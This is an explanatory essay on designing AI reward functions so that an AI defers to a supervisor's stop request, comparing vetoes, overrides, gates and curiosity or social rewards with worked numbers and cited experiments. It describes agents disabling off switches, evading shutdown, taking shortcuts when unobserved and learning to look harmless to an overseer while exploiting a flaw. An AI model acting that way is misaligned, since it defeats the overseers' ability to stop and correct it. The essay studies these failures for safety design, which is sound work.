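Weighted sums and strict priority both compare plans by their scores. A veto removes forbidden plans before the AI chooses, while an override replaces an action the AI has already chosen. A gate doesn't restrict the choice but gives task reward only if the AI has deferred. Each can prevent a refusal, but the AI learns different things from each, some of them unwelcome. The evidence comes from proofs, arithmetic, simulated agents and robots, and experiments on language models.

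### Removing plans before the choice

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a formula for a veto. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the AI would choose action $a$ in situation $s$. A forbidden action gets a probability of zero, and a permitted one gets

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of all the permitted actions.

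Suppose the AI in the interrupted experiment would choose CONTINUE 70% of the time, EVADE 20% and STOP 10%. A veto on any plan with a deference score below 1 removes CONTINUE, and the remaining probabilities sum to $Z = 0.3$. The AI then chooses EVADE two-thirds of the time and STOP one-third. If it instead always picks the remaining plan with the highest total score, it chooses EVADE every time.

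As with strict priority, no increase in task reward can bring CONTINUE back. But strict priority compares each plan with the best one available, while a veto compares it with a fixed standard. Once several plans meet that standard, tiny differences in deference between them no longer matter, so the AI has no reason to spend all day testing its connection.

Like a filter, though, a veto leaves the AI's values unchanged, so the AI will choose CONTINUE as soon as someone lifts the veto or the veto fails to block that choice.

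#### Setting the threshold

A veto that relies on a learned deference score will make mistakes. Suppose the true score is 1 for plans that defer and 0 for refusals, but the AI's estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The last two columns show the average number of refusals the veto would miss in a narrow search and a wide one.

| Veto plans with estimates below | Acceptable plans vetoed | Missed out of 1,000 refusals | Missed out of 100,000 refusals |
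|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 6 | 621 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.03 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

The AI will pick a plan that the veto wrongly lets through if that plan scores highest on the other drives. An AI that searches more widely is more likely to find such a plan, so it needs a stricter threshold, which also rules out more acceptable plans.

These numbers are probably optimistic, because they don't account for an AI that looks for plans that fool the veto. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. Also, no threshold can separate EVADE from STOP, because their measured deference is the same.

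False vetoes can be dangerous too. At a threshold of 0.8, the veto removes STOP about 16% of the time, which leaves EVADE as the only plan if it passes.

#### When nothing is left

If the veto removes every plan, $Z$ is zero and the formula is undefined, so designers have to supply a fallback. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter for robots that looks for the safe action closest to the one the robot proposed. If it finds none, a separately trained fallback policy takes over. An AI running a chemistry experiment would need a similar fallback, because stopping halfway through a step could be dangerous.

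A fallback may prevent harm without teaching the AI much. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that once a hard filter takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the agent's policy. The result therefore gives little information about how the policy should change. If all of an AI's proposals fail, it also can't tell which one came closest to passing unless the designers record how far each fell short. The paper proposes a gradual transition to the safe behavior, so that the agent keeps getting useful feedback as it approaches the limit.

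### Overriding the AI's choice

A supervisor who stops an AI partway through its work overrides an action it has already chosen. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied what an agent learns when this happens repeatedly. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody meant the interruptions to discourage outdoor work.

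Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior, not as an event in its environment. The learning algorithm then processes a forced stop as though the agent had chosen to stop. Whether this biases the agent depends on how it updates its estimates.

A forced stop doesn't lower Q-learning's estimates of the actions before it, because Q-learning assumes the best next action will follow. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, including a forced stop, so it learns lower values for situations that lead to forced stops. In one of the paper's proofs, Sarsa learns to stay where it earns 0.9 per step without interruption, although it could earn 1 per step elsewhere if it weren't interrupted there.

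The interrupted experiment shows why this matters. Leaving deference aside, working online earns 13 if no request comes and 4 if the supervisor stops the AI, while working offline earns 12. If the chance of a stop is $p$, an AI that takes interruptions into account values working online at

$$13 - 9p$$

and goes offline once $p$ exceeds one in nine. An AI that ignores interruptions compares 13 with 12 and stays online, where the supervisor can stop it. It has not learned to defer, but it has no reason to choose EVADE. As with utility indifference, this works only if going offline makes the AI's work slightly worse.

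The result seems to conflict with Russell and Zimdars's finding that an agent with several drives should use Sarsa. Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of the algorithm, may resolve this. It updates its estimates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces the agent to take a different one. If each drive's estimates are learned separately this way, they should reflect conflicts between the drives without being affected by forced stops, though no one seems to have tested this.

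Safe interruptibility also has an awkward requirement. To learn what its work is worth without interruptions, the agent must sometimes carry on after someone presses the button. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail at random and make failures rarer over time. One schedule that satisfies their proof has the button work at step $t$ with probability

$$1 - \frac{c}{\ln t}$$

where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes failures rarer but slows exploration. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is hard to recommend for a powerful AI.

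An agent that expects no interruptions also won't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong note that if people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should leave its work in good order beforehand. They suggest that handling this kind of regular shutdown may need a completely different solution.

#### Which algorithms try to avoid overrides

Langlois and Everitt extended this work to any system in which the action an agent chooses may differ from the one it carries out. They distinguished two ways an agent can avoid overrides. It can move to a situation where overrides are less likely, for example by disabling its off switch, as in EVADE. It can also change its policy so that the override doesn't trigger, perhaps by making itself look harmless to an overseer.

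They tested both in a small simulation with a flawed reward. The agent could work in a simulator or in the real world. In the simulator, it earned 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In the real world, it earned 2 or 3 respectively. Before the agent worked in the real world, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulator. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor made it abort, for a reward of −3.

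Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that ignores overrides tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor kept catching them. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulator, where it could earn 1 point by exploiting the flaw without oversight. The fourth method, evolution strategies, tries variations of a policy and favors those that earn the most reward. It found a policy that completed the task properly in the simulator and exploited the flaw in the real world. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs.

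Langlois and Everitt say the agents that earned the least reward are arguably preferable here, because they make the flaw obvious. An agent trained purely for total reward learned to deceive its overseer, although no one directly rewarded deception.

They also used two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small tests for learning agents. In one, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa usually left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, the agent could drink whisky that made its later movements partly random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank the whisky, while the other two methods avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions will also ignore harmful changes, like the whisky's effect, unless its designers decide in advance which changes it should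 learn about.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* also lists policy gradient methods as not safely interruptible without modification. Researchers now use these methods widely to train language models. A brain-like AI might be even harder to keep unaware of interruptions, because it would plan with a learned model of the world, and an accurate model would include a supervisor who sometimes presses the button.

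Good behavior in such tests can also be accidental. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the same environments without explaining the rules. On the off-switch test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden safety score, near the estimated maximum, while GPT-5-mini averaged −17.77. But Qwen's reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

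#### Learning to need fewer overrides

Recent work in robotics often aims for the opposite, teaching a robot about its filter so that the filter needs to intervene less. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. The paper considers a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of situations from which it can always avoid failure. It proves that an agent trained with this filter can eventually perform as well as the best possible safe agent, provided that the same filter stays in place when the agent is put to use. In simulated tests, the filtered agents had no safety violations during training and matched or outperformed agents without a filter.

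If failure meant that the supervisor could no longer stop the AI, a perfect filter would block EVADE. But someone would have to define that failure exactly and work out which actions lead to it. The theorem also doesn't cover what the agent would do without the filter. Training doesn't discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions as long as the filter replaces them with good ones.

Other researchers train the robot to propose fewer such actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) penalizes the distance between the action a robot proposes and the one its filter allows. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and trains the policy through the filter, so that the policy can adapt to the filter's interventions.

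Learning to avoid overrides is useful for a robot that must not fall over, but in a supervised AI it may be what Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. This is because the AI can avoid an override either by behaving acceptably or by avoiding situations where someone might step in.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives an example with a simulated lander. A supervisor pressed an emergency stop if the craft descended too quickly near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid the stop learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed.

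Pronovost and colleagues explain this by how much the agent can learn from each intervention. If a supervisor steps in whenever the agent departs from the ideal action, only the ideal policy avoids every intervention. If the supervisor blocks only one bad action, many policies avoid intervention, and most of them may be useless. Their method also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that is already partly competent at the task, and the craft landed when they used this method. A veto on CONTINUE alone is a weak intervention in this sense, because the AI can still choose EVADE. Staying close to earlier behavior would help only if the AI had previously worked online and accepted requests.

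*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. This seems sensible whatever the combination rule, but it doesn't remove an AI's reason to evade them.

### Paying for the task only when the AI defers

A gate lets the AI refuse but removes the reward it would gain by refusing. Suppose that in the interrupted experiment, the reward code gives the task reward only if the deference score is 1 and adds the other rewards as usual.

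| Plan | Task reward after the gate | Curiosity, social and deference | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| STOP | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| CONTINUE | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| EVADE | 9 | 4 | 13 |

STOP now beats CONTINUE without a large deference weight. If the task rewards were ten times as large, STOP would earn 41 and CONTINUE still only 3. A larger task reward therefore gives the AI less reason to refuse under this gate, whereas it gives more under a weighted sum. Unlike a veto, a gate also changes what the AI values, because a value function trained on the gated reward assigns a low value to refusing. But EVADE still scores highest because its measured deference is perfect.

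If the request came before the AI had done any work, STOP would earn only its 1 deference point, while CONTINUE would still earn 3 from curiosity and social reward, so the designers would have to gate those rewards as well.

Designers would also have to decide how long the gate stays closed. Suppose the experiment has six steps left, each worth 1 task point. If the gate closes only for the step on which the AI refuses to stop, the AI loses 1 point but earns the other 5 by continuing, whereas it earns nothing more if it stops. To remove that incentive to continue, the gate has to stay closed until the AI stops.

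The gate also has to be open when nobody has made a request. If the AI had to obey a request before it could earn any task reward, it would have a strong reason to provoke one.

A gate, like a veto, can leave an AI with nothing to learn from. If the AI refuses to stop in every training attempt and the gate covers all its rewards, every attempt earns zero. Methods such as GRPO then favor none of the attempts, even if the AI nearly stopped in one of them.

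### A comparison on mathematics problems

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, compared several combination rules on a language model with about 30 billion parameters. The model solved mathematics problems and had three rewards, with correctness first, reasoning quality second and conciseness third. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Another language model graded the reasoning, and the conciseness score for an answer of $L$ tokens was

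$$S = 1 - 0.5\,\frac{L}{16{,}384 + L}$$

For the weighted sums, Jang and colleagues used GDPO, which standardizes each reward before adding them. They tried equal weights and then gave correctness 5 and 25 times the weight of the other two. The gated version paid for reasoning quality and conciseness only when the answer was correct. With $C$ for correctness and $Q$ for reasoning quality, the reward was

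$$R = \frac{C\,(1 + Q + S)}{3}$$

Their own method, lexicographic routing, starts from specialist models that each do well on one or more of the rewards. The main model writes an answer, and the training code checks it against the rewards in order of priority. The specialist for the first reward on which the answer scores too low then teaches the main model. For example, a wrong answer goes to the correctness teacher however short it is. A further step removes any part of a teacher's correction that conflicts with a higher-priority teacher's correction.

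The researchers tested each model on three sets of competition problems, with 50 answers per problem.

| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Weighted sum, 1:1:1 | 55.9% | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| Weighted sum, 5:1:1 | 60.7% | 0.673 | 0.862 |
| Weighted sum, 25:1:1 | 70.0% | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Correctness gate | 73.4% | 0.739 | 0.799 |
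| Lexicographic routing, two specialists | 74.5% | 0.772 | 0.798 |

With equal weights, the model cut its average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and got many more problems wrong. Even with a weight of 25 on correctness, it was slightly less accurate than before training. With equal weights, the gate improved all three scores, and routing improved the top two more than the gate did.

The comparison changed more than the gate, which weakens this striking result as evidence for gates. A plain sum of the three average scores, without rescaling, is higher for the starting model (2.21) than for the one trained with equal weights (2.08). The collapse therefore more likely came from GDPO's rescaling, which can make small differences in length count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers.

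Routing also relied on specialists that the researchers had already trained. Averaging the two specialists' parameters, with twice the weight on the one for correctness and reasoning, gave 73.5% accuracy and a reasoning score of 0.762, both slightly better than the gate's results. Routing did, however, add a benefit beyond having good teachers. When the researchers assigned the two specialists as teachers at random, the model kept only 30% of the best specialist's accuracy gain, compared with 103% under the full method.

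With four specialists and five ranked rewards, routing kept 91% of the gain in accuracy and 89% of the gain in the correctness of the reasoning. No other method that produced a single combined model kept more than 57% of the first or 64% of the second. Scores for checking answers and for efficient reasoning, which ranked lower, ended slightly below those of the starting model. Without the step that removes conflicting corrections, routing kept only 54% of the accuracy gain. With two specialists, that step hardly ever applied.

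Most of these figures come from a single training run. Jang and colleagues repeated only the two-specialist version of routing, whose accuracy ranged from 74.1% to 75.1% over three runs. The damage from equal weights is far too large to be chance, but the one-point gap between routing and the gate is less certain.

Routing also provides a training signal when every answer to a question is wrong. A gated reward gives all of those answers zero, which leaves nothing to learn from, while routing still sends each one to the correctness teacher. Using routing for deference would require a teacher that already defers reliably, and nobody has one for a brain-like AI.

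The top priority in these experiments was correctness, not deference, and none of the rewards gave the model a reason to resist correction. The training code could check correctness against an answer key, which a deference gate would not have. The starting model already got 71% of the test problems right, so the correctness gate probably opened often during training. A deference gate would matter most in conflict cases, which may be rare.

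### A gate written backwards

Even a short conditional reward is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write research proposals, which another model judged on nine yes-or-no criteria. Five were primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four were secondary, such as writing and length. The paper describes its reward as lexicographic, with primary criteria coming before secondary ones. If $P$ is the number of primary criteria a proposal meets and $S$ is now the number of secondary ones, the printed rule is

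$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4 \\ P + S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The secondary criteria therefore count only when the proposal fails at least two primary ones. The last column below shows the reward with the two cases swapped.

| Primary met | Secondary met | Reward as printed | Reward with the cases swapped |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 8 |
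| 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 5 | 9 |

Under the printed rule, a proposal that fails two primary criteria can earn 7, while a perfect one earns 5. Fixing one of the two failures would reduce the reward to 4. According to the paper, ignoring the secondary criteria keeps them from diluting the signal once a proposal is nearly good enough, and counting everything gives the model more to learn from early on. Both aims are reasonable, but the formula can lower a proposal's reward for reaching the threshold of four primary criteria. Swapping the cases would make every proposal that reaches the threshold earn more than any that doesn't.

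The trained model does not seem to have exploited the reversal. After one round of feedback, it scored higher than the untrained model on all five primary criteria, including method (58% against 39%). Its proposals met an average of about 3.2 primary criteria, so many of them probably fell below the threshold, where the reward is simply the number of criteria met out of all nine. Training also lasted only 100 steps, and a stronger model or a longer run would have had more opportunity to learn that failing two primary criteria gave a higher reward than meeting them all.

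A deference gate with the same mistake would give task reward only while the AI was deferring too little, and more training would make the AI better at staying just below the threshold. Designers can catch this kind of error before training. The *EvoIdeator* rule has only 30 possible combinations of primary and secondary counts, so they could list them all and check that no failing combination gets a higher reward than a passing one. The same check would not catch EVADE, because the formula may be correct while the deference score it receives is wrong.

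## Adding a curiosity reward

The task reward for finishing an experiment is about the same every time, but the curiosity reward could be close to zero on the tenth run and very large on a run with a surprising result. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes lists curiosity among the few rewards in textbook reinforcement learning that depend on more than an agent's visible behavior. Two AIs could take identical actions in identical laboratories and receive different curiosity rewards because one already knew the result.

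Designers therefore can't calculate the deference margin from the plans alone. Experiments with simulated agents, video games and language models provide good evidence on how curiosity competes with task reward. There is very little evidence on how curiosity affects deference, so claims about that effect rest mostly on argument.

### Three ways to calculate it

The oldest method rewards an agent for being wrong. The agent predicts what will happen next, and its reward is the distance between the prediction $\hat{s}$ and the actual result $s'$:

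$$r_{\text{error}} = \|\hat{s} - s'\|$$

A second method rewards novelty. The agent keeps a memory $M$ of the situations it has encountered, and its reward is the distance $d$ from the new situation to the most similar one in memory:

$$r_{\text{novelty}} = \min_{m \in M} d(s', m)$$

A third method rewards learning progress, which is how much the prediction error $e$ falls when the agent updates its model:

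$$r_{\text{progress}} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose an AI's predictions of a thermometer's readings are off by 8 degrees at first and by 1 degree after some practice. The prediction-error reward falls from 8 to 1, while the learning-progress rewards add up to 7 and then stop. If the thermometer is broken and gives random readings, the predictions stay off by about 8 degrees, so the AI keeps getting a prediction-error reward of about 8 but, on average, almost no learning-progress reward.

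Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that can't stop watching static. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) trace both the error and progress formulas to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. They add a second network that learns how much error will remain however long the agent trains, and subtract that amount from the current error. In a small grid world that mixed predictable and random events, their agent learned faster and built a more accurate model than agents rewarded for prediction error or for visiting rarely seen places.

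### A reward that jumps

All three rewards normally shrink as an agent gets used to its surroundings, but they can rise again. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) trained an agent with a curiosity reward based on learning progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are very rare. The curiosity reward gradually declined, then jumped after about 20 million steps when the agent entered a part of the game it had never reached.

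The same thing could happen in the interrupted experiment. With a curiosity reward of $c$ for finishing, CONTINUE earns $11 + c$ and STOP earns $4 + w$, so the AI stops only if

$$w > 7 + c$$

At the original curiosity reward of 2, the deference weight has to exceed 9. If a strange reading halfway through raises the curiosity reward to 12, the weight has to exceed 19. A weight of 15 is 6 above the threshold in the ordinary case but 4 below it when the strange reading appears.

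Averages would hide this problem. If one experiment in 20 produced such a surprise, the average curiosity reward would be 2.5 and the average weight needed would be 9.5. A weight of 15 would look more than sufficient, yet the AI would refuse to stop whenever it was about to make such a discovery. Supervisors may also be more likely to stop an experiment when something unexpected happens, so stop requests could be most common when the weight is too low. Tests on familiar tasks would not reveal these refusals.

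The larger reward affects the AI's choice only if the AI expects it. An AI that has run only dull experiments might stop without realizing what it was giving up. But a good planner would learn that strange readings often lead to more discoveries, and would therefore value continuing more.

### Curiosity against the task

An agent can also neglect its task to satisfy its curiosity. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) found that agents could learn to play many Atari games from curiosity reward alone. But when the researchers put a noisy TV in a maze, agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly. Some still reached it consistently after enough training.

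Hou and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a car in a valley. In one version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. An agent rewarded for a type of prediction error visited 91% of the possible situations without this control and only 13% with it. An agent rewarded for learning progress visited 77% without it and 67% with it. Rewarding progress therefore made the agent much harder to distract, but this agent explored less than several others when there was no noise.

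If an AI is rewarded for prediction error, a noise source such as a broken sensor could keep its curiosity reward high indefinitely. The AI might then resist an instruction to leave the sensor as strongly as it would resist one to abandon a real discovery, and its resistance would not fade.

#### Chen's constrained method

A good fixed weight for curiosity is hard to find even without noise. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Objects in the corridor changed places at the start of each attempt, so they always looked new. An agent trained on the sum of task and curiosity rewards was drawn to the corridor and did worse than one trained on task reward alone.

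The researchers then compared methods on 61 Atari games. The curiosity reward came from random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network and its remaining error measures novelty. An agent with this reward added at a fixed weight had only a 49% chance of beating one trained on task reward alone. The addition helped in games where points are rare, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and hurt in others.

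Their own method, a form of constrained reinforcement learning, trains two policies with separate value estimates. One is trained on task reward alone, and the other on task and curiosity rewards together. The method raises the weight on task reward when the second policy earns less of it than the first, and lowers the weight when it earns more. It had a 65% chance of beating training on task reward alone and a 59% chance of beating a method that steadily reduced the curiosity weight during training. In most games it shifted toward the task over time, but in a few, such as *Carnival*, it gave curiosity more influence late in training. The gains were less consistent with a different curiosity reward.

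The constraint seems to matter more than having two policies. A rival method with two similar policies but no constraint did no better than a fixed curiosity weight with rescaled task rewards when each was compared with using task reward alone.

Chen and colleagues suggest that their method could balance other added rewards. To protect deference, designers could compare the full AI with a version trained only to defer, and raise the deference weight whenever the full AI deferred less. They wouldn't have to choose a required level of deference, but the weight would still adjust too slowly to respond to a discovery made during an experiment.

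#### Turning curiosity down

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the simpler option of multiplying the curiosity reward by a factor that can shrink over time. If that factor fell to 0.1, the discovery worth 12 would add only 1.2, and a deference weight above 8.2 would be enough.

Byrnes would eventually turn curiosity off altogether. In *The technical alignment problem*, he argues that leaving it on is dangerous, since an AI curious enough about the digits of π might want to cover the Earth in computers that calculate them. He also expects that turning curiosity off would eventually make a capable AI more capable. But it is hard to know when to do this. Designers might have to find out by trial and error, using AIs that could be trying to deceive them, and Byrnes has no great answer to this problem.

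### Exploration in language-model agents

We may learn little about a curious brain-like AI from today's language models. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents explore by sampling varied outputs from a fixed network. They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions through experience, chooses actions for what it expects to learn and retains the improvement. A brain-like AI with a curiosity drive would probably meet this definition.

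Researchers have nonetheless added exploration rewards to language-model training. Older methods are hard to transfer because, according to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), counting visits doesn't suit such a large range of possible outputs, and many alternatives require extra networks. *CDE* (2025) instead rewards a model for writing answers to which it assigns low probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can increase this kind of reward by writing incoherently. Amayuelas and colleagues object that the reward measures the model's own output, not what the model has learned about its environment.

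The more useful idea in *CDE* may be its limit on the bonus, which can't exceed a set fraction of the task reward. If that fraction were one-fifth in the interrupted experiment, CONTINUE could earn a curiosity bonus of at most 2, and the discovery would no longer raise the deference weight needed. However, the limit would rise with the task reward, and it would be zero whenever the task reward was zero, which is often when an agent most needs to explore.

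Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalize repetition instead of rewarding novelty. The agent loses a fixed amount whenever an observation matches one from earlier in the same attempt, and otherwise gets nothing:

$$r = \begin{cases} -k & \text{if the observation is a repeat} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On simulated household tasks and online shopping, agents trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with recent alternatives, and made fewer invalid or repeated moves.

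This rule suits deference in one respect, because no discovery can earn more than zero. It might also discourage an AI from repeatedly trying a blocked action, since each attempt would return the same error message. But an AI waiting for its supervisor's approval would also keep receiving the same observation, and would lose $k$ points at every step. Designers would have to exempt waiting from the penalty, or the AI would have a reason to act without approval.

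Too little exploration can also be unsafe. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models in a grid world where a supervisor was sometimes present to punish a shortcut. The models took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent and never discovered the safe route. Increasing model size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters didn't help. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions where agents would come across them, and even under the best conditions the agents ignored most of the solutions they found. An agent this inattentive could also overlook signs that its supervisor wanted something different.

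### What the AI is curious about

An AI could be curious about things its supervisors want it to leave alone, including the off switch. Under the novelty formula, a locked file stays just as far from everything in the AI's memory, so forbidding access preserves the reward for looking. Under the prediction-error formula, the AI would be especially curious about the oversight system if the AI had rarely been shut down and couldn't predict what would happen.

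The supervisor might act as a noisy TV. People's decisions are partly unpredictable, so an AI rewarded for prediction error could keep doing odd things to see which ones led to a stop request. This would break the requirement that an AI not provoke its own shutdown. A learning-progress reward should reduce the problem, because it would fade once the AI had learned whatever was predictable about its supervisor.

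Curiosity about what the supervisor wants could instead support deference. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) trained a language model with a reward for learning about the person it was talking to, which encouraged it to ask useful questions. The paper reports that this improved the model's alignment with individual users. An AI with a similar reward might ask why its supervisor wanted to stop the experiment before deciding what to do.

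A curiosity reward carries two risks. It would shrink as the AI became confident that it understood its supervisor, even if the AI was wrong. Also, as Byrnes stresses, an AI can understand people's intentions without sharing them, so learning more about its supervisor could make it better at manipulation.

Elon Musk has argued more broadly that a curious AI would favor humanity because people make the universe more interesting. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes him calling this his best idea for AI safety, and disputes the plan. Even if he is right that such an AI would want people around, it could study them without obeying them.

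The effect of rewarding an agent for learning about a user is the only one of these with experimental support here, and that work concerned personalization rather than accepting correction. None of the experiments above gave an agent a curiosity reward for investigating its own off switch.

### Combining curiosity with deference

Designers who combine the rewards in a weighted sum need to set an upper limit on the curiosity reward. The table shows the deference weight needed for STOP to score higher than CONTINUE when curiosity has no limit, when it has a limit of 3, and when a gate gives no curiosity reward after a refusal.

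| Curiosity reward for finishing | No limit | Limit of 3 | Gate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| 40 | 47 | 10 | 7 |

Another option is to make the AI return its curiosity reward at the end. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* cites a 1999 theorem about rewards of the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ could measure how much the AI knows in a given situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Such rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. If the code resets $\Phi$ to zero whenever the AI stops or finishes, the total is the same for every plan, so a discovery adds nothing to the case for refusing. The theorem covers only the best policy, though, and an AI partway through training could still refuse to stop in order to learn more.

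Strict priority for deference rules out CONTINUE no matter how large the curiosity reward is, but curiosity could still lead the AI to inspect its off switch if the deference score didn't penalize that. Strict priority with no slack could also suppress useful exploration, because an unfamiliar action usually has some small chance of interfering with oversight.

A gate that permits exploration only within approved limits seems the best fit for this drive. Designers can list the instruments, files and topics an AI may explore without fully defining deference. Several systems for simulated agents and robots use related ideas. *Guardian* (2025) applies a fixed external rule that marks each action as permitted or forbidden, and the agent explores freely among the permitted ones. *ActSafe* (2024) searches a safe set of policies for the one that will encounter the most uncertainty, and the set can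 grow as the agent learns. *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (2025) combines an exploration reward with a penalty each time a safety filter intervenes. That penalty could teach an AI to avoid its overseers as well as danger.

Suppose the approved limits in the interrupted experiment require an open connection and no outstanding stop request. EVADE then earns no curiosity reward, however interesting the result, but it still beats STOP by 6 points because of its task and social rewards. If the gate covered task reward as well, STOP would earn 5 and EVADE only 2, so the AI would stop. This works only because the gate checks the connection, so the AI could still earn the gated rewards if it kept requests from arriving in some other way.

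The limits also give the AI a new incentive to persuade its supervisor to extend them. If a discovery worth 12 points lies just outside the limits, the AI could exaggerate the benefits of extending them or hide the risks. Designers could reduce this incentive by having someone other than the AI propose any extension. They would also need to check that the AI had learned where its curiosity reward ends, since an AI that has always earned reward for exploring new places may expect a reward for exploring a forbidden one.

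## Adding social rewards

A curiosity reward usually favors continuing an experiment, but a social reward can favor either stopping or continuing when someone asks the AI to stop. The AI has a reason to stop if refusing would displease its supervisor, and a reason to continue if stopping would disappoint a user. The effect on deference therefore depends on whose feelings affect the reward and on what the AI learns to do to please people. Byrnes has a detailed but speculative theory of how social rewards work in the human brain. The experimental evidence comes mostly from language models that flatter their users.

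### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Sympathy Reward is the pleasure a person gets when someone they like or admire seems happy, and the displeasure they get when that person seems to be suffering. Approval Reward is the same reaction when the other person is thinking about them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) traces both to one proposed circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose output is roughly

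$$r = f \times a \times p$$

Here $p$ is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. The factor $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is a burst of arousal that reflects how much seems to be at stake in the encounter. Byrnes would probably keep $f$ positive in an AI, so that it would never enjoy anyone's suffering.

The circuit reacts to feelings, so it can't directly detect what the other person is thinking about. But Byrnes argues that it often fires during eye contact or a greeting, when the other person's attention is on oneself, and that the brain learns from those moments to want approval. When the circuit fires while the other person is busy with something else, the brain learns to want that person to be happy. Just imagining someone's feelings can trigger either reward.

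Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward to make an agent want a future in which people feel more pleasure and less pain. Approval Reward has more varied effects. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) lists seeking credit, avoiding blame, pursuing status, following social norms, and taking pride in following them even when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is why deferring to the people we are helping seems natural to us. An AI trained by reinforcement learning would lack this reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and he says nobody knows how to do that yet.

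The theory has only indirect support. Rats will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly toward it, but Byrnes grants that a simpler reaction, such as enjoying the sound of a happy squeak, might explain this. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which people received rewards linked to another person's happiness. They came to care more about that person, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. The experiment suggests that reward can create concern for others, though it doesn't test the proposed circuit.

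### When people disagree about stopping

In the interrupted experiment, task and curiosity rewards together favor CONTINUE over STOP by 8 points. If $S$ is the social reward for each plan, the deference weight has to exceed

$$8 + S_{\text{CONTINUE}} - S_{\text{STOP}}$$

The table shows how much this could vary, with invented social rewards.

| Situation | Social reward for STOP | Social reward for CONTINUE | Deference weight needed |
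|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| A refusal would anger the supervisor | 0 | −9 | None |
| A user pleads with the AI to continue | −5 | 1 | 14 |
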